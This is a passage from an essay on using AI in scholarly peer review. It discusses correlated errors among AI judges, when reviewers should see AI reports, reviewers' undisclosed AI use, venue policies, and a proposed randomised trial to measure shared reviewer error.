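Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18 votes. Adding any number of similar models could raise it only to about 2.6. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.79. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

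Judging sentences is very different from reviewing papers. The study also counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been defensible readings. But later studies also found that AI models tend to err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models comparing chatbot answers provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster.

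Shared error is central to Baumann and colleagues' case that today's AI should not write reviews. They argue that human biases vary between reviewers and partly cancel out, while an AI system repeats its own biases on every paper. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. Similarity is an imperfect measure of shared error, because two reviews that correctly point out the same false theorem will also look alike.

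They also found that human scores predicted acceptance at ICLR 2026 better than scores from AI-generated reviews, with an AUC of 0.822 against 0.710. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who decided on acceptance had read the scores and may have trusted the human ones more.

The best reply is that keeping reviewers independent helps little if each finds few errors. Three independent reviewers who each find 30% of errors find 66% between them, which is less than a single AI that finds 70%. AI reviews also compare well with good human ones. King and Worthington had three former journal editors judge ten pairs of reviews, and the editors judged the AI review better in 87% of comparisons, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks their paper claims too much. In a larger study, *On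 the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing reviews of 82 papers. Costello (2026), in *Prompt from new AI reviewer paper*, quotes the study's finding that AI reviewers were competitive with even the top-rated human ones. The study also lists redundancy among its three AI reviewers as a weakness.

This reply is a good argument for using AI, but not for letting it replace people or influence all of them. The AI in the example misses 30% of errors, and if it misses the same kinds in every paper, a whole field can overlook them. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models an extreme case, in which an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer and only some of those that disagree. Suppose the AI is wrong about a question, 70 of 100 papers are right, and the other 30 share the AI's error. If it accepts all 30 of those and 40% of the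 70, the published record contains 30 wrong papers and 28 right ones, and readers who follow the majority will believe the wrong answer.

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test each AI tool before using it, rather than ban AI assistance. They accept that AI may suit tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as finding invented references.

### Who should look first

Showing reviewers the report only after they have submitted their own findings seems to keep those findings independent. The new Alignment journal plans to do this with reports from services such as Refine, to stop the AI's findings from anchoring reviewers' opinions.

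Gans points out that even a late report can change what reviewers investigate, if they know in advance which issues it will cover. A reviewer who expects the AI to check the equations may skip them. Nobody would then be looking for the errors the AI misses, and AAAI's system missed about a quarter of the planted errors in its correctness category. A journal could choose not to tell reviewers what its AI checks, but regular reviewers would soon learn this from the reports.

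A late report also saves reviewers no time, because they have already done the routine checks. In the example with 200 errors, the total found is 151, the same as when neither reviewer gets the report, although the reviewers can then help the editor sort the AI's flags. With one informed reviewer the total is 158, but that figure assumes that the report makes a reviewer better at finding what the AI missed. Until someone has tested that assumption, the late report is probably the safer choice for a journal whose reviewers are willing to look at the paper twice.

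### Reviewers who already use AI in private

A journal that withholds its AI report from a reviewer cannot stop that reviewer from getting a similar one elsewhere. In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, an editor describes asking an expert to judge a paper's theory and receiving comments almost entirely on its methods. The second reviewer's report had a very similar structure and also concentrated on the statistics. The editor could suspect that the reviewers had used AI, but could not prove it from the reports.

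Current estimates of AI use measure several different things.

| Source | Reviews or reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 | 21% AI-generated |
| A January 2026 study | *Nature Communications* reviews in 2025 | About 12% AI-generated |
| *Organization Science* | Part of 10,389 reviews over five years | More than 30% with some AI use |
| Frontiers, a publisher | Survey of 1,645 researchers | 53% of reviewers have tried AI in reviewing |

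Scalene, a newsletter about peer review, summarises the January study, and WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) covers the *Organization Science* analysis. The first three estimates come from detection software, which responds to wording. The software may count a reviewer who finds every problem alone and has a chatbot write up the notes, but miss one who asks a chatbot for the paper's weaknesses and rewrites them by hand. Only the second reviewer is a problem for Gans's proposal. The Frontiers survey is more informative here because, according to *AI in peer review* (2025), it found that only around 19% use AI to examine methods, statistics or the logic of an argument.

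AI-assisted reviews also seem more generous. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites *The AI Review Lottery*, which found AI assistance in 15.8% of reviews at an earlier ICLR. Borderline papers with such a review had an acceptance rate 4.9 percentage points higher. AI assistance was not randomly assigned, so the reviewers who used it may just be more lenient. But in tests by Baumann and colleagues, GPT models gave papers an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3.

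Reviewers' secret use of AI reduces the advantage of Gans's proposal but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. Suppose 21% of reviewers secretly use a tool that affects them exactly as the journal's report would, and that informed reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5. In the example with 200 errors, the reviewers then find an average of about 157 if the journal gives the report to one of them, compared with 153 if it gives the report to neither and 152 if it gives it to both.

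Gans adds that sharing the report openly can be better than withholding it, if reviewers then rely less on private tools that make similar errors. Even then, giving it to only one reviewer may be better than giving it to both. Bhargava and colleagues make the related argument that a journal that produces an official report can measure how far reviewers follow it, which it can't do when they use unknown tools with unknown prompts.

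### What conferences and journals allow

The rules for reviewers differ widely.

| Venue | AI use by reviewers |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Allowed, including for writing reviews |
| ICML 2026 | Either banned or allowed for understanding the paper and polishing text, depending on the policy for that paper |
| NeurIPS 2026 | No sharing of submissions with language models that the conference has not approved |
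| *JCI* and *JCI Insight* | Banned |

The *JCI* journals, which publish medical research, reaffirmed their ban in November 2026. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* that one of their objections is the loss of confidentiality when a reviewer uploads an unpublished manuscript. They extend the ban to private and local models, partly because the journals cannot verify which kind of model a reviewer has used. The NeurIPS rule also appears in a section on confidentiality. If the journal produced the report on its own secure system, it would avoid much of this risk because reviewers would not need to upload anything.

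Bans are hard to enforce. ICML put watermarks in its PDFs to detect reviewers who gave them to a language model. It flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking a ban that the reviewers had explicitly accepted, and rejected 497 papers as a penalty. Yet 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the watermarks evidently caught only a small part of the use. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 230 publications and institutional records and found little direct evidence of how people adapt once a venue introduces a policy on AI.

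### Testing the proposal

Gans suggests that journals randomly vary who receives the AI's report and compare how much reviewers disagree. The journal doesn't need to know how good each paper really is. Suppose two reviewers score each paper, and their errors are independent unless both have read the report. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Who gets the report | Average squared difference between the two scores | Error variance of the average score |
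|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.0 | 1.000 |
| One | 3.5 | 0.875 |
| Both | 2.0 | 1.000 |

The journal observes only the differences and can work out the rest:

1. Two uninformed reviewers differ by 4.0, so each has an error variance of 2.0.
2. An informed and an uninformed reviewer differ by 3.5, so the informed one has a variance of 1.5.
3. Two informed reviewers with independent errors would differ by 3.0. They differ by only 2.0, which means that 0.5 of each one's variance comes from an error they share.

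Reviewers agree most when both have the report, but their average score is no more accurate than without it. An editor who took agreement as a sign of quality would therefore make the mistake of giving the report to both. The journal needs the group in which only one reviewer sees the report to tell whether reviewers agree more because they have become more accurate or because they are copying the same mistakes.

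This method cannot detect an error that all reviewers make, since it cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. It also measures only the accuracy of scores. To count the mistakes reviewers find, researchers would need papers with planted errors, including some that the AI had missed. They could also add a few false flags to the AI's report and count how often reviewers who saw it repeated them. A fourth group could receive the report only after submitting their reviews.

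Such a trial would have to be fairly large. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the pair finds 58% of the errors that the AI missed when one reviewer sees the AI's report, and 52% when both do. Detecting that difference reliably would take around 1,100 such errors in each group. With five per paper, that means about 220 papers and 440 reviews per group, or more if reviewers who find one error in a paper are more likely to find the others.

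The closest existing test is the 2026 NeurIPS experiment, which randomly assigns reviewers to three conditions, two of which include AI. If the conditions are equally likely, a paper with two participating reviewers has a one in nine chance that neither has AI, a four in nine chance that only one does, and a four in nine chance that both do. The organisers could therefore compare how much reviewers disagree in each of these groups without running another trial. However, the reviewers talk to the model separately instead of reading the same report, so their errors may overlap less than they would under a journal's official AI review.
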